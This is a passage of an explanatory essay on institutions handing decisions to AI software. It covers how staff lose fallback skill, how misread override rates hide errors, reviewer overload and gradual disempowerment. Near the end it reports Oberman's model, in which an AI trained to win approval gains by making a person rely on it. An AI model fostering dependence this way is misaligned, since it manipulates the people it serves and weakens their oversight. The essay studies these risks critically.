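Several of these roles would matter even if the reviewer never corrected an error. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw criticised the *Mathews* test in 1976 for focusing on accuracy and cost and overlooking the dignity of the people involved. Someone who loses her income may want the person responsible to listen to her, even if that won't change the result. She may also want reasons, so that she can decide whether to appeal or what to do differently next time. A community may want somebody to answer for decisions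 made in its name.

Not everyone accepts that these reasons require a human decision. *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), by the legal scholar Aziz Huq, argues that people might be better served by a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Human officials can be rude, biased or inconsistent, and a polite hearing does little to make up for an avoidable mistake. Software that applies a clear rule can also report the exact reason for a decision, such as an income $40 above the limit, more reliably than an official who decides by impression.

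Reviewers who only click "approve" serve none of these purposes. They show the claimant no respect, because they haven't heard her. They can't explain a decision on a file they haven't read, and it is unfair to hold them responsible for a result they had no time to examine. Their approval may even do harm if it leads the claimant to believe that someone considered her case and found it weak.

An institution that wants to treat people with dignity can often do so by letting them talk to someone, which costs less than reviewing every file. Suppose the claims office refuses 12,000 claims a month and one refused claimant in ten asks for a conversation. At $30 each, the conversations would cost $36,000 a month, while reviewing every claim would cost $600,000. The staff would need the power to reopen a case, because a sympathetic conversation with someone who can't change anything may leave the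 claimant feeling worse.

Accountability may not require a reviewer for each case either. The manager who chose the software and the cut-off score had months to think about decisions that affect every claimant. Chiodo and colleagues argue that making a system's decisions easier to explain can make it harder to assign responsibility for them. If a claim goes back and forth between an officer and the software ten times, each step may make sense on its own while nobody can tell whose mistake led to the refusal. A manager who knows the error rate, can switch the system off and must answer for its results can less easily blame the software or the officer.

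## How does lost practice make delegation hard to reverse?

A manager who wants to switch a system off needs people who can do the work without it. That ability, called fallback skill, declines when delegation leaves people with less practice. Their work then compares less well with the software's, which gives the institution a reason to delegate more, and its staff practise even less.

In the claims office, this could happen through a series of sensible decisions. Reviewing the second-riskiest tenth of claims gains $12,000 a month if reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors. Suppose the reviewers used to decide claims from scratch but now only check the software's decisions, and their catch rate falls to 40 percent. Reviewing that tenth now loses $12,000 a month, so the manager stops it. The reviewers then have half as many files to learn from, and their catch rate may fall again. To restore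 it, the office would have to pay for reviews that lose money until the reviewers improved.

The loop can also stop by itself, because the riskiest tenth of claims contains so many errors that reviewing it pays as long as reviewers catch more than about 11 percent of those errors.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on automated industrial processes. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to an operator, who mostly watches the machine and takes over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation, because by then the process is behaving abnormally. But the operator gets less practice than her predecessors did, so she needs more training than they did. Bainbridge also saw that the problem can stay hidden for years, because the first people to supervise an automated plant have often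 run it by hand, unlike later operators. More recently, Catalini, Hui and Wu raised the same concern about junior staff who lose their routine work.

### What do the studies of skill loss show?

The closest evidence from current work comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, comparing colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it came into routine use and in the three months after. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) reports that across 1,443 procedures, the share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, with a statistical range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop. The true effect could therefore be slight or very large.

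The doctors had not been randomly assigned to use AI, and something else may have changed between the two periods. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, mention effort and the mix of patients as possibilities. If the later patients were younger, for example, doctors would have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill. Exposure to AI still predicted lower detection after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, notes that the Budzyń paper now carries a correction and that other researchers have disputed the claim that AI caused the drop, so he treats the paper as one piece of evidence among several.

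Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost skill. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they are unlikely to have forgotten within months what an adenoma looks like. They may have got used to waiting for the software to mark adenomas, a habit they could perhaps drop within days. Lost practice makes delegation hard to reverse only if recovery is slow.

Experiments can isolate the cause better. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI help affected programmers who were learning an unfamiliar software library. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reports that programmers who leaned on the AI gained little speed on average and were worse afterwards at reading and debugging code unaided. Gan and Gan point out that the results also varied with how people used the AI. The experiment is good evidence that AI help can stop people from learning something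 new, but it doesn't show that experienced programmers lose what they already know. A school study by Bastani and colleagues (2025) has the same limit. Students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more practice problems, but scored below classmates who had never used it once they lost access.

Aviation provides evidence on people who already had the skill. In a simulator study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, summarised by Gan and Gan, recent flying practice was a better predictor of how well pilots flew a precision approach by hand than total experience or time since flight school. Another study found that pilots who relied on automation kept their skill at handling the controls better than the mental skills that manual flight requires. Neither study shows how much of the difference practice caused, since pilots who often fly by hand may do so because they are good at it. But older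 research on many kinds of task also found that mental skills fade faster than physical ones without use, and claims handlers, judges and loan officers rely almost entirely on mental skills.

None of these studies tracks the second half of the loop, in which an institution delegates more because its staff have lost skill. The argument for that half relies on mathematical models.

### How much of the work must people keep?

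By 2026, AI was generating about three-quarters of Google's new code, which engineers then approved. Singh and colleagues model a firm in a similar position. The AI does the job better than the worker, except when it fails and she has to take over. The firm chooses the share of the work, *h*, in which she stays actively involved. A larger share lowers output today but maintains the skill she will need when the AI fails.

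In the model, the worker loses skill on the work left to the AI, at a rate *γ*. She learns only from the work she is involved in, and only because the AI sometimes fails, which it does with probability *π*. The rate of learning is *φ*. Her skill stays constant when the loss equals the gain:

*γ*(1 − *h*) = *φ·h·π*, or *h* = *γ*/(*φπ* + *γ*).

If the two rates are equal, she must keep 77 percent of the work when the AI fails 30 percent of the time, and 99 percent when it fails 1 percent of the time. In the second case, about one of the 99 tasks she handles in every 100 goes wrong, and what she learns from it makes up for the one task she left to the AI. Bauer applies the same formula with his own estimates and gets 92 percent for radiology, where he assumes a 10 percent failure rate, and 75 percent for software development, where he assumes 30 percent.

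Taken literally, the formula implies that an institution can hardly use a nearly perfect system without losing its fallback, but this result depends on the assumption that people learn only from failures, and on how fast they learn from them. The table shows the share of work a person must keep under other assumptions. In the last two columns, people again learn and lose skill at the same rate, but simulator training restores part of the skill they would lose if they did no real work.

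| AI's failure rate | Learning as fast as loss | Learning 10 times as fast | Training restores half the loss | Training restores 90% of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 77% | 25% | 38% | 8% |
| 10% | 91% | 50% | 45% | 9% |
| 1% | 99% | 91% | 50% | 10% |

Fast learning helps a lot when failures are common but very little when they are rare, because the person has almost none to learn from. Planned training works at any failure rate. If it restored all of the lost skill, the person would not need to do any of the real work to stay skilled.

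Ordinary cases probably teach people something too. If handling one adds half as much skill as leaving one to the AI removes, a person can keep her skill steady by doing about two-thirds of the work, however rare failures become. Singh and colleagues also consider people who learn by working alongside an AI that functions properly. If these people gain and lose skill at the same rate, they need to keep half of the work, whatever the failure rate.

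The share of work people must do to maintain their skill rises as the AI becomes more reliable, but the share a firm wants to leave to them tends to fall. In the model, a firm whose workers can't leave involves them less if it expects fewer failures, because it will need them less often. It also concentrates its effort on the least skilled workers, who have the most to learn and are the cheapest to bring up to a useful level.

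Workers who can change jobs may prefer an employer whose work builds their skills, which gives firms a reason to keep them involved. This mostly helps people who are already nearly as good as the AI, since extra skill raises their future wages most. But if workers largely ignore whether a job builds skills, firms invest even less in their skills than they would if the workers couldn't leave, because a rival may benefit from the investment.

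### A better checker can leave a weaker reserve

An institution can let skill decline even if it cares about every error. Gan and Gan model an organisation whose staff and automated checker both look for errors, though the checker is sometimes unavailable. The organisation chooses how much practice and training to provide, and it bears the full harm from every error that gets through. A better checker catches more of the errors that skilled staff would have caught, so skill is worth less while the checker works, and the organisation maintains less of it.

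Their simulation compares three checkers, each after a long period without interruption.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

People without special training would detect 12.6 percent of the errors, so the organisation with the best checker can fall back on little more than that. It starts retraining at once and has nearly caught up after ten periods, but most of the damage happens before then.

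These results come from assumed values, not measurements of real organisations. In the simulation, checkers are unavailable about a fifth of the time, but the best one is still worth having. Over a long period, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, while the one with the weakest misses 15 percent. These figures assume that errors are no more common when the checker is down. If about 40 percent of all errors occurred while it was down, and the organisations had not prepared for this, the best checker's advantage would disappear. Errors could cluster this way if one faulty software update both disabled the checker and introduced errors.

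An organisation could require itself to detect at least half of all errors even when its checker is down. In the simulation, this rule doesn't raise the combined cost of errors, practice and training with the two weaker checkers, because the organisation already has enough skill to meet it. With the best checker, the rule raises that cost by about 15 percent.

A plan to retrain people after a failure doesn't meet such a requirement, because training takes time. Suppose staff lose 10 percent of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have an effect. They would need to start about 37 percent above the minimum skill level to stay above it until then. Accepting more false alarms during the interruption works faster. In the organisation with the best checker, letting staff wrongly flag 20 percent of good work instead of 5 percent raises the share of errors they detect when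 the checker first fails from 21.5 percent to 50.6 percent. A claims office could do the same by holding back more payments for a few weeks.

### Gains now and losses after the manager has left

Managers have less reason to preserve workers' skills if they expect to leave before those skills are gone. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models a job in which AI raises output immediately but gradually erodes the worker's skill. In the paper's first version, since revised, a manager who expects to stay three years has AI do 26 percent of the work, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14 percent.

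Their formulas also give the effect on output. The table compares output with and without AI, assuming that the AI's share of the work stays constant from the start.

| | Manager chooses | Worker chooses |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of the work | 26% | 14% |
| Worker's skill in the long run | 75% of her potential | 86% of her potential |
| Output at the start | 22% higher | 13% higher |
| Output after three years | 5% higher | 5% higher |
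| Output in the long run | 6% lower | 1% lower |

Under the manager's choice, output drops below its original level after about five years. By then the manager has left, and the record from their three years in the job contains only gains.

The worker's own choice also lowers her output slightly in the long run. She foresees this and accepts it because the early gains are worth more to her. In the augmentation trap, someone else's decision leaves her worse off over her whole career than she would have been without the AI. In the model, a worker can't fall into the trap if she controls how much she uses the AI and values her skill only for what it adds to her output.

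Whether skill loss leads to more delegation depends on what the tool does. If the tool is much more useful to skilled workers, a worker who loses skill benefits less from it, uses it less and recovers some of her ability. The example in the table is of this kind, so output can fall in the long run even without a feedback loop. If the tool mainly replaces skill, less skilled workers use it more and lose skill faster. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, workers who start below about a third of their potential eventually lose all their skill, while those who start above that threshold reach their full potential. The threshold is higher when the manager has a shorter time horizon, so a worker who would have reached her full potential can instead lose all her skill.

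### Staying with AI after the benefit falls

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a group of people who each work with or without AI and tend to copy colleagues who do better. The model sets the value of an expert's unaided work at 1. Work done with AI has the same value whatever the person's skill. People gain skill while they work unaided and lose it while they use AI.

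Experts in the model switch to AI only if its value exceeds 1. Once everyone has switched and lost their skill, a person who gives up AI can do almost nothing at first, so in the main example the group returns to unaided work only if the value of AI falls below 0.32. Between 0.32 and 1, both outcomes are stable, and whether the group uses AI depends on whether it was already using it.

A temporary rise in AI's value can therefore have a permanent effect. In one set of simulations, where people also occasionally try the other way of working at random, AI is worth 0.6 at first and most people don't use it. Its value then rises to 1.2, perhaps because the provider cuts its prices, and later returns to 0.6. If people reconsider their choice about once a week, a 15-week rise has no lasting effect. After a 17-week rise, the group keeps using AI in every simulation, even though the work is worth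 only 0.6 and its members used to do better by themselves.

Going back would be worthwhile for a person who could wait. At the example's relearning speed, someone with no skill left would match the AI after four to five weeks and recover her losses after about 11 weeks. But people in the model compare only what they and their colleagues earn at the moment, so many give up too early. An institution that plans ahead could pay them to keep going, but this is harder if the skill is slow to learn. If adapting took five years instead of five weeks, she would need about 11 years to recover her losses, and few managers plan that far ahead.

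In Lambiotte's model, the speed of relearning determines how far the value of AI must fall before people return to working without it. Doubling that speed raises the threshold from 0.32 to 0.49, so the value doesn't have to fall as far. Slower skill loss leaves the threshold unchanged, but a temporary benefit from AI must then last longer to have a permanent effect. An institution that wants to be able to go back should invest in ways to retrain people quickly. In some simulations, skill held by people who still worked unaided did about three times as much to bring the group back as the same amount held by AI users. This suggests keeping one team that works without AI, though Lambiotte has not fitted the model to data from any real workplace.

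### Rules that require practice

For some dangerous jobs, regulators set a minimum amount of practice instead of leaving it to employers. Gan and Gan describe the American rules for nuclear reactor operators and airline pilots. To keep an active licence, a reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role every quarter. Anyone who falls short has to complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise certain emergencies, in a simulator if necessary. An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

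These rules break the loop by requiring a minimum amount of practice, however good the automation becomes. The required shifts total 56 or 60 hours a quarter, about 11 percent of full-time work. Much of that is work the plant needs anyway, so the main extra costs are simulators, instructors, tests and time away from other duties. Practice would add more to costs in a claims office that had automated nearly everything, because staff would no longer get any from their ordinary work.

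Both industries have operated under such rules, which shows that mandatory practice is feasible but is weaker evidence that the rules preserve enough skill. The pilot study links recent practice to better manual flying, but it doesn't compare pilots with and without a legal minimum. Three takeoffs and landings also don't test whether a pilot can cope with a rare fault.

In 2013, after an increase in manual handling errors, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, the transport department's inspector general found that the agency was not in a good position to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

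The claims office could require each reviewer to spend a tenth of her time deciding old claims without seeing the software's recommendation. Reviewing the riskiest claims costs $60,000 a month, so this would add about $6,000. If the practice kept the catch rate at 60 percent rather than letting it fall to 40, reviewers would catch 280 more errors a month, worth $112,000. The office would need to use old claims with known answers, so that reviewers can learn from their mistakes. It would then need to test reviewers on new claims, because a record of training hours measures only attendance.

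### When is a skill not worth keeping?

People have given up many skills without regret, and an institution that preserved every one would waste a lot of time. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved students' arithmetic and problem-solving. These findings are evidence against the idea that handing a task to a machine always makes people less able. But the students were still being taught mathematics, so the reviews are better evidence that a tool can support learning than that people keep skills they no longer use.

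Letting a skill lapse can also be the right choice. Caosun and Aral give data entry and standard letters as examples of work where AI alone can do better than a fully skilled person, so output stays higher even after people lose the skill. Gan and Gan write that an organisation may need few or no people in reserve if a second system can take over, outside experts can arrive in time or the decision can safely wait.

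When people are the only fallback, the value of their skill depends on how often the institution will need it. Suppose the claims office no longer needs routine review, but keeping staff in practice still costs $6,000 a month. If the software failed for a month, skilled staff would prevent $1 million more in losses than unskilled staff. If such a failure happens once every ten years, their skill is worth about $8,300 a month, which is more than the practice costs. At one failure every twenty years, it is worth only about $4,200 a month, and the office should let the skill lapse.

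The office probably doesn't know which of these rates is right. Even ten years without a failure would be weak evidence, because such a run would still have a 5 percent chance of happening if failures came every three or four years on average. If an institution gives up a skill because the automated system has a good record, rebuilding that skill may also take longer than a failure lasts.

The office would need some skilled people even if its software never stopped working, because auditors have to recognise wrong decisions. A small team could do this, and it would keep its skill by deciding a random sample of a few hundred claims each month without the software. The team could also train others, but it couldn't handle 100,000 claims a month if the software stopped working, so the office would need a way to postpone most decisions.

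## When does delegation feed on itself, and what stops it?

Lost practice is one of several ways that handing over some decisions can lead an institution to hand over more. How far this process goes depends on how strongly each step encourages the next.

Suppose an agency gives 10 percent of its decisions to software, and each percentage point it delegates leads it to delegate another *r* points later. The first 10 points lead to 10*r* more, those lead to 10*r*², and so on. If *r* is less than 1, the total approaches 10/(1 − *r*).

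| *r* | Share of decisions the software ends up making |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 100% |

When *r* reaches 1, each step is as large as the one before, and the process stops only when the agency has no decisions left to delegate. Weak loops can also combine into a strong one. A loop with an *r* of 0.3 would stop at 14 percent by itself, but three such loops together would lead to full delegation if their effects add up. In practice *r* changes. It may fall because the remaining cases are harder, or rise because the people who could have handled them have left.

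Growth in delegation is weak evidence of a loop, because better or cheaper software can produce the same pattern. An agency that delegates 10 percent of its decisions one year, another 5 percent the next and another 2.5 percent the year after may be in a loop with an *r* of 0.5, or it may be buying software that improves by less each year. To tell the difference, we would have to look at a period when the software and its price stayed the same. If delegation kept growing during that period, that would suggest a loop.

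### When poor review looks like good software

Suppose two offices each review 10,000 decisions, and their reviewers never override a correct one.

| | Careless office | Careful office |
|---|---|---|
| Software's errors | 200 (2%) | 50 (0.5%) |
| Catch rate | 25% | 100% |
| Overrides | 50 (0.5%) | 50 (0.5%) |
| Errors left | 150 | 0 |

Both managers see an override rate of 0.5 percent. If the manager of the careless office mistakes this for the software's error rate, she will think the software is 99.5 percent accurate and give reviewers less time. If they then catch only 10 percent of its errors, the override rate drops to 0.2 percent, and the software seems to have improved.

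The override rate does measure what review currently achieves. If each error costs $400, review prevents an average loss of $2 per decision in both offices, so a review that costs $6 loses money in both. But careful review would prevent an average loss of $8 per decision in the careless office, enough to pay for itself. The manager may also treat 0.5 percent as the software's error rate when deciding where else to use it. On claims where an error costs $2,000, she would expect to lose $10 per claim but would actually lose $40.

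Even an attentive supervisor may never learn how good the software is. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models a doctor who decides, with a machine's advice, whether each patient needs a biopsy. She doesn't know whether the machine is better than she is, and she can check its advice only when she orders a biopsy.

Suppose a better machine flags 90 percent of patients with cancer and 10 percent of healthy ones, while a worse machine flags 70 and 20 percent. Under the model's rule, each flagged patient who turns out to have cancer raises the doctor's odds that she has the better machine by 29 percent, and each false alarm halves them. If 10 patients in 100 have cancer and she follows the better machine, she will find about nine cancers and nine false alarms. Her trust falls even though the machine is performing as the better machine should. It would have risen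 if she had also counted the 81 healthy patients the machine correctly did not flag.

Once her trust is low enough, she goes by her own judgment and orders biopsies for some patients the machine would have sent home. She finds that the machine was often right about them, so her trust recovers and the cycle repeats. With these numbers, it continues forever if fewer than about 23 percent of patients have cancer.

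If more than about 44 percent of patients have cancer, she may instead end up permanently following a machine that is worse than she is, because she sees only the cases it flags. With 60 cancers among 100 patients, for example, following that machine gives her 42 correct flags and eight false alarms, so her trust in it grows.

The model therefore predicts too little delegation in some settings and too much in others. ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where de Véricourt and Gurkan work, notes that people who keep overriding a good algorithm may do so because their work prevents them from learning that it is better, not because they are averse to algorithms. The model leaves out some feedback that real doctors get, because a patient with a missed cancer usually comes back.

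### Cheap work and scarce reviewers

Software can also make it so easy to produce decisions, applications and reports that people can no longer review each one. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that people can review everything properly only if the number of items multiplied by the time each needs doesn't exceed the time reviewers have. Otherwise, they must skip some items or rush.

For the table, suppose that 5 percent of items contain an error, that reviewers with 30 minutes per item catch 60 percent of the errors, and that their catch rate falls proportionally when they have less time.

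| Items | Time for each | Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 minutes | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| 2,000 | 15 minutes | 30% | 30 | 70 |
| 4,000 | 7.5 minutes | 15% | 30 | 170 |

The institution finds 30 errors each time, so it sees no sign of trouble while the number it misses grows more than eightfold. It catches fewer errors per item, which makes the work look better. Too much volume can therefore also lead the institution to misread override rates.

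In academic publishing, according to Naito, a study of more than two million preprints found that authors who adopted language models increased their output by 24 to 89 percent, depending on their field and background. Gan and Gan report that submissions to ICLR, a large AI conference, rose by 60 percent between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled in the same year, when the conference began requiring reciprocal reviewing. This relieved the bottleneck in reviewing, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, grew by only 32 percent, so each had 14.1 submissions instead of 11.6.

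Some peer reviewers have also handed over their judgment to AI. Naito cites an estimate that 21 percent of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI. At two other conferences in 2025, about one in 20 accepted papers had passed human review with at least two references that AI had probably made up. Evidence from patent offices suggests that reviews get worse when reviewers have less time. When a promotion reduces examiners' hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

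This would be a full loop only if weaker review led to more submissions. Authors who notice that hurried reviewers accept weak papers have a reason to submit more, and a conference that lets AI write reviews has less reason to limit submissions. But the figures don't show either effect, so they are better evidence of pressure on reviewers than of a loop.

Hiring may not keep up with the workload. Naito calculates that if the workload grows by 30 percent a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years. This assumes that the workload compounds while the number of reviewers doesn't. ICLR's requirement partly avoids this problem, because new authors can become reviewers.

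### When the budget assumes the software

When an institution saves money on review, it soon spends that money elsewhere. In the hypothetical claims office, reviewing all 100,000 claims for ten minutes each takes about 104 full-time people, while reviewing only the riskiest tenth takes about 10. Suppose the manager switches to the smaller review. The office then gives the $540,000 it saves each month to other departments and starts promising customers a decision within a day.

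A year later, she finds that errors cost far more than she thought, and she wants full review back. She now has to request $540,000 a month in new spending, hire 94 people who will lack practice, and break the promise to customers. The main obstacle is that other departments now rely on the money. Recruitment is a smaller problem. If each person costs $10,000 to hire and train and stays for two years, this adds only 44 cents to the cost of each $6 review.

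Managers may make such cuts because they misjudge what the software has replaced. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, calls this capability masking. AI produces work that looks complete, so managers assume it has also replaced the skill and knowledge behind that work, and they hire fewer people. The costs of checking the work and of losing people who understand it appear later. Managers can make this mistake in good faith. Rohde draws on existing research and has no new data on how often it happens.

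People can easily misjudge the gains. In a 2025 trial that Rohde cites, run by the AI-testing research organisation METR, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they used AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the 19 percent is out of date. But a manager who had set deadlines by the programmers' impressions would have counted on time savings that didn't exist.

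A firm can also invest less in people before the software is ready to replace them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls this anticipatory disinvestment. If a firm expects AI to do a job in five years, it has less reason to train people for it now. The resulting shortage of trained people makes the firm more likely to adopt AI.

### From one office to a whole society

Kulveit and colleagues extend the idea of such loops to the economy, culture and government. They argue that people could lose control of all three even if no AI system tries to seize power. Their argument has six premises, and critics have challenged most of the later ones.

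The first premise is that these systems now broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will continue to. The second is that they do so both because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because the systems need human work. A government funded by taxes needs productive, fairly cooperative citizens, and it needs soldiers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily.

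The third premise is that people lose influence if AI does this work instead. They would earn less and have less power as consumers, and their strikes would no longer threaten anyone. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, objects that the income from AI would still go to people who own capital, and that governments could tax it. The likely result would then be a small group with enormous power rather than a loss of power for everyone. The difference may be slight for someone who owns no capital, but it affects the remedy. Broader ownership and higher taxes would address concentrated wealth without keeping people in jobs that AI does better.

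The fourth premise is that institutions already reward some harmful goals, and that AI will pursue those goals more effectively than people do. For example, if an insurer profits from wrongly refusing claims, a claims handler may quietly approve one that software would refuse. One objection in the critical notes is that people could have truthful AI assistants that warn them and represent their interests. Another is that if AI really shares people's goals, handing over decisions could leave people better off, and refusing could be a serious mistake.

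One of the paper's authors answered this objection in a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. Even if everyone has a loyal AI representative, the representatives may fail to solve problems that require cooperation. States in an arms race could each send a brilliant AI negotiator and still not reach a deal, much like the two navies that both drop human approval. The author was not certain, and said the outcome depends on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together.

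The fifth premise is that losses in one area cause losses in others. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government pays everyone an income. The payments ease people's economic losses but weaken them politically, because they now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Companies that profit from AI can also use some of those profits to influence laws and public opinion.

Jedlička (2026, *Why do we need social singularity?*) objects that this account includes only feedback that makes things worse. In Jedlička's view, people see what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and technology has never simply dictated how societies use it. Jedlička adds that people also act on what they expect, as when depositors ruin a sound bank because they believe it will fail. Fear of AI could therefore cause major conflict before AI has replaced many people.

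In terms of the formula, Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loops add to *r*, and Jedlička argues that they left out the responses that subtract from it. If the loops together give an *r* of 0.9 and resistance subtracts 0.4, a first step of 10 grows to a total of 20 instead of 100. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect AI to help governments predict and suppress it. That is a reason to think resistance could fail, but it doesn't show that it will. Robodebt gives both sides some support, since it harmed hundreds of thousands of people before legal challenges stopped it.

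The last premise is that if all these systems drift away from what people want, people will lose the ability to influence what happens or, in the worst case, to meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could be permanent. According to the critical notes, it is unclear why the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves, and a gradual process leaves time to respond. The notes include a guess that everyone losing power, despite AI that does what its users want, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

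*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that the process might begin when teams of people and AI outcompete people who work alone, even if the teams' work reflects human values less well. Testing the larger argument would require a measure of human influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes. That share would have to include decisions that people approve without examining them, or the measure would overstate human influence.

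### Failures and customers who complain

A visible failure can break a loop because it supplies evidence that ordinary review missed. For instance, Amazon added checks after its shopping site failed. Failures are most likely to have this effect when the damage is sudden and people can trace it to its cause. Michigan's false fraud accusations, by contrast, reached people one at a time, and the agency took about two years to begin double-checking them. Liability can break a loop earlier, since an institution that expects to pay for errors has a reason to look for them before anyone sues.

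Customers can also slow delegation if they want to deal with a person and can take their business elsewhere. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna said customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost, which had lowered quality, and that customers should always be able to reach a person. Klarna began recruiting people to provide support remotely.

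*The human bottleneck and accountability*, a commentary on the case, calls this a reversal and says the AI had failed to deliver on its promise. Klarna's own statements describe a smaller change. The company added people for customers who wanted them while continuing to expand the AI's work. In November 2025, it said its assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before it started hiring them.

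The case shows that a company can bring back some human service after cutting it, at least where customers notice poor quality and new staff can probably learn the job quickly. It isn't evidence that most customers prefer a person or that people resolve the same complaints better, and it is weak evidence about benefit agencies, whose clients can't go to a competitor.

### Random audits without the software's answer

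An institution can look for errors without waiting for complaints. It can draw cases at random, including ones nobody flagged, and have people decide them without seeing the software's answer. A senior colleague then examines every case where the person and the software disagree.

Suppose the careless office audits 600 decisions this way. If the software is wrong 2 percent of the time, the sample should contain about 12 of its errors, and if it is wrong 0.5 percent of the time, about three. If the software is wrong 2 percent of the time and people deciding alone are wrong 5 percent of the time, the senior colleague will have about 40 disagreements to sort out. She can then compare the software's 2 percent error rate with the 0.5 percent override rate and see that ordinary review catches only a quarter of the errors.

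Audits can't find mistakes that people and the software both make. They are also harder in medicine, because a doctor can't order biopsies for healthy patients to test a machine and has to follow them over time instead. Gan and Gan recommend regularly testing how well staff detect errors. These tests can also reveal automation bias and automated checkers that have failed unnoticed.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models a person who takes advice from an AI. In each round, her reliance grows by a fraction *η* of the gap between its current level and full reliance, and fades by a fraction *δ* of its current level. If both rates are constant, it settles at *η*/(*η* + *δ*). At 10 and 5 percent, she ends up following the advice two-thirds of the time. This can happen even if all the advice is harmless, so auditing the software's answers won't necessarily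 show how dependent people have become on it.

In the model, an AI trained to win a person's approval may gain from making her more reliant on it, but only if their relationship lasts long enough. In one example, the AI does best by just answering when sessions last 15 rounds, but by building reliance when they last 16. Clearing its memory often enough removes that incentive, and capping its influence limits how much control she can lose. Neither measure undoes the effects of advice she has already followed. An office could roughly cap the software's influence by withholding its recommendation on a fixed share of files, which the office could also use in its audits.

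### Caps on volume

When reviewers have too much work, an institution can limit how much comes in. In 2026, arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each person to two submissions a month.

Naito shows why slowing growth can do more than adding staff. If reviewers have twice as much time as they need, cutting the workload's growth from 30 to 15 percent a year gives them about five years before they are overloaded instead of 2.6. If growth stops, they never reach that point. A per-person limit doesn't stop growth if the number of submitters keeps rising. Naito therefore proposes a cap on the total workload, estimated from features that anyone can count, such as pages and references, with a waiting period for people who want to exceed it. In simulations based on assumed values, the cap delays overload by a median of three years compared with extra review capacity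 alone. Most of the simulations lose that advantage if the cap's effect fades within about six years.

Caps also delay good work, and a benefit agency can't turn away people in need because its staff are busy. But it can cap the accusations it makes, for example by pursuing only debts that an officer has checked. That rule would have kept Robodebt much smaller, though the scheme's income averaging would still have been unlawful.
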